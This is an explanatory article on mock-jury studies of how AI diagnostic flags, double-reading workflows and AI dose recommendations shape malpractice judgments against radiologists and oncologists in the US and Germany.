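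It is reasonable to be more lenient with a radiologist who missed a bleed if an AI system that rarely misses anything also missed it, because the bleed was probably hard to see. A high rate of false alarms is a weaker excuse for missing a bleed that the AI flagged. If half of the flagged scans are normal, a flag still means there is about an even chance of a problem before anyone looks at the scan, so the radiologist should look very carefully.

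The researchers suggest that the jurors may have been reacting to the general idea that AI makes mistakes. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Telling jurors the error rates would correct that belief, but a judge or an expert might also have to explain what the rates imply.

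### Reading the scan twice

A second experiment changed the radiologist's procedure and kept the AI's answer the same. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, gave 282 people another version of the brain story. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms. Doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a bleed worse, so they need a scan to rule out bleeding. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

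Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's answer. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it. The final diagnosis was the same in both versions.

| Procedure | Sided with the patient | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, after the AI's answer | 106 of 142 | 74.7% |
| Two readings, before and after the AI's answer | 74 of 140 | 52.9% |

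The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. A perfect explanation of the AI's output would have been identical in both versions, so it couldn't account for the difference. The verdicts changed because of two decision conditions, the order in which the radiologist saw things and the number of times they looked.

The figure for one reading is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, which used the same hypothetical case. The figure for two readings is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist who used no AI. The second reading therefore seems to have removed the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI, but this compares different experiments with different participants.

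### Better care or its appearance

The jurors were right to consider the procedure. Before reading the case, they learned that a radiologist must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), this instruction is about conduct, and a careful radiologist can still miss a bleed. Someone who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer has at least done some independent work.

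But nothing in the story showed that two readings were better for the patient. The radiologist in the second version missed the bleed twice, the second time after a warning, and a strict juror could have counted that against them. The AI was also right, so the patient would have been better off if the radiologist had deferred to it.

Carey reports in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that Bernstein and colleagues expect two readings to make radiologists more accurate by making them less likely to anchor on the AI's answer. That is plausible, but the evidence for judging first is mixed. Judging first didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds with a failing AI system. In *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an AJMC interview, Bernstein says researchers still need to examine whether such procedures improve diagnosis.

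The radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions, so the suggestion in Carey's article that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp it can't be right as it stands. Jurors may have assumed that a radiologist who read the scan twice spent longer on it, or that one who had already reached a view had a better reason to stick to it. They may just have thought that two readings sound more careful than one. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the study didn't explore the reasons.

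The experiment changed two things at once, since the second radiologist looked at the scan more often and also looked before seeing the AI's answer. A larger experiment could separate these effects by adding a version in which both readings come after the AI's answer. It could also vary the length of the readings. If jurors preferred two readings of ten seconds each to a single reading of five minutes, they would be rewarding the appearance of care. Another version could tell jurors how many bleeds radiologists catch with each procedure. If they ignored that information, a hospital could protect itself in court with a procedure that doesn't help patients.

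A real double reading takes time, as Bernstein acknowledges. Carey quotes Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the radiology company vRad, who found that an average radiologist faces a malpractice claim about once every 100,000 scans, or every seven years. That is about 65 scans a day over 220 working days a year, or a little over seven minutes each in an eight-hour day. This is close to the caseworker's quota. A two-minute extra reading of every scan would add more than two hours a day.

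A hospital that won't pay for those two hours might still introduce the procedure. Radiologists would then glance at the scan, record "no bleed", open the AI's answer and look again. The form would show two readings, and jurors could recognize the first as a glance only if they also saw how long each reading took and how many scans the radiologist had to finish that day.

vRad does something different, which may take less time. It runs the AI after the radiologist has signed the report. If the two disagree, a second radiologist examines the disagreement and can send the case back, though the first radiologist still decides whether to change the report. The extra work then falls on a small number of cases.

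### Safety in agreeing with the AI

Judgments like those of the mock jurors may also affect decisions that never reach a court. In the Penn State article, Baird says that radiologists risk too much by disagreeing with AI, because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who doubts an AI flag may therefore order another scan to be safe, which means more testing and worry for the patient.

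This also holds beyond American juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated a 2021 American experiment in two countries. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated how reasonable the physician's decision was, from 1 to 7.

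Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received shows what the AI's support is worth.

| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

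Every group rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The differences are modest, at most about three quarters of a point. Four of the six are statistically significant. The exceptions are the German public's ratings of the nonstandard dose and the German physicians' ratings of the standard one. Following rules set in advance, the researchers excluded nearly half of their American recruits for failing attention checks or not finishing the survey.

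People may have good reason to treat an AI system's recommendation as evidence that a treatment was sensible, especially if the system is accurate. But a physician who knows that people judge treatment this way has a personal reason to follow the advice even when they disagree with it. Patients may benefit if the AI is better than the physician, but when it is wrong about a particular kind of patient, fear of a lawsuit discourages the physicians best placed to notice the error from overriding it.

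In these experiments, each participant read a short text and answered alone. Real jurors hear rival experts and argue with one another, which could weaken or strengthen these effects. But hospitals and insurers can react without a verdict, because they settle most claims based on what they think a jury would do.

A hospital can reduce the pressure on radiologists to agree with the AI. It could tell them how often the AI is wrong, and keep those figures in case a jury needs them. It could also ask for a one-line reason whether they accept or reject a flag, so that disagreeing isn't the only choice that takes extra work.
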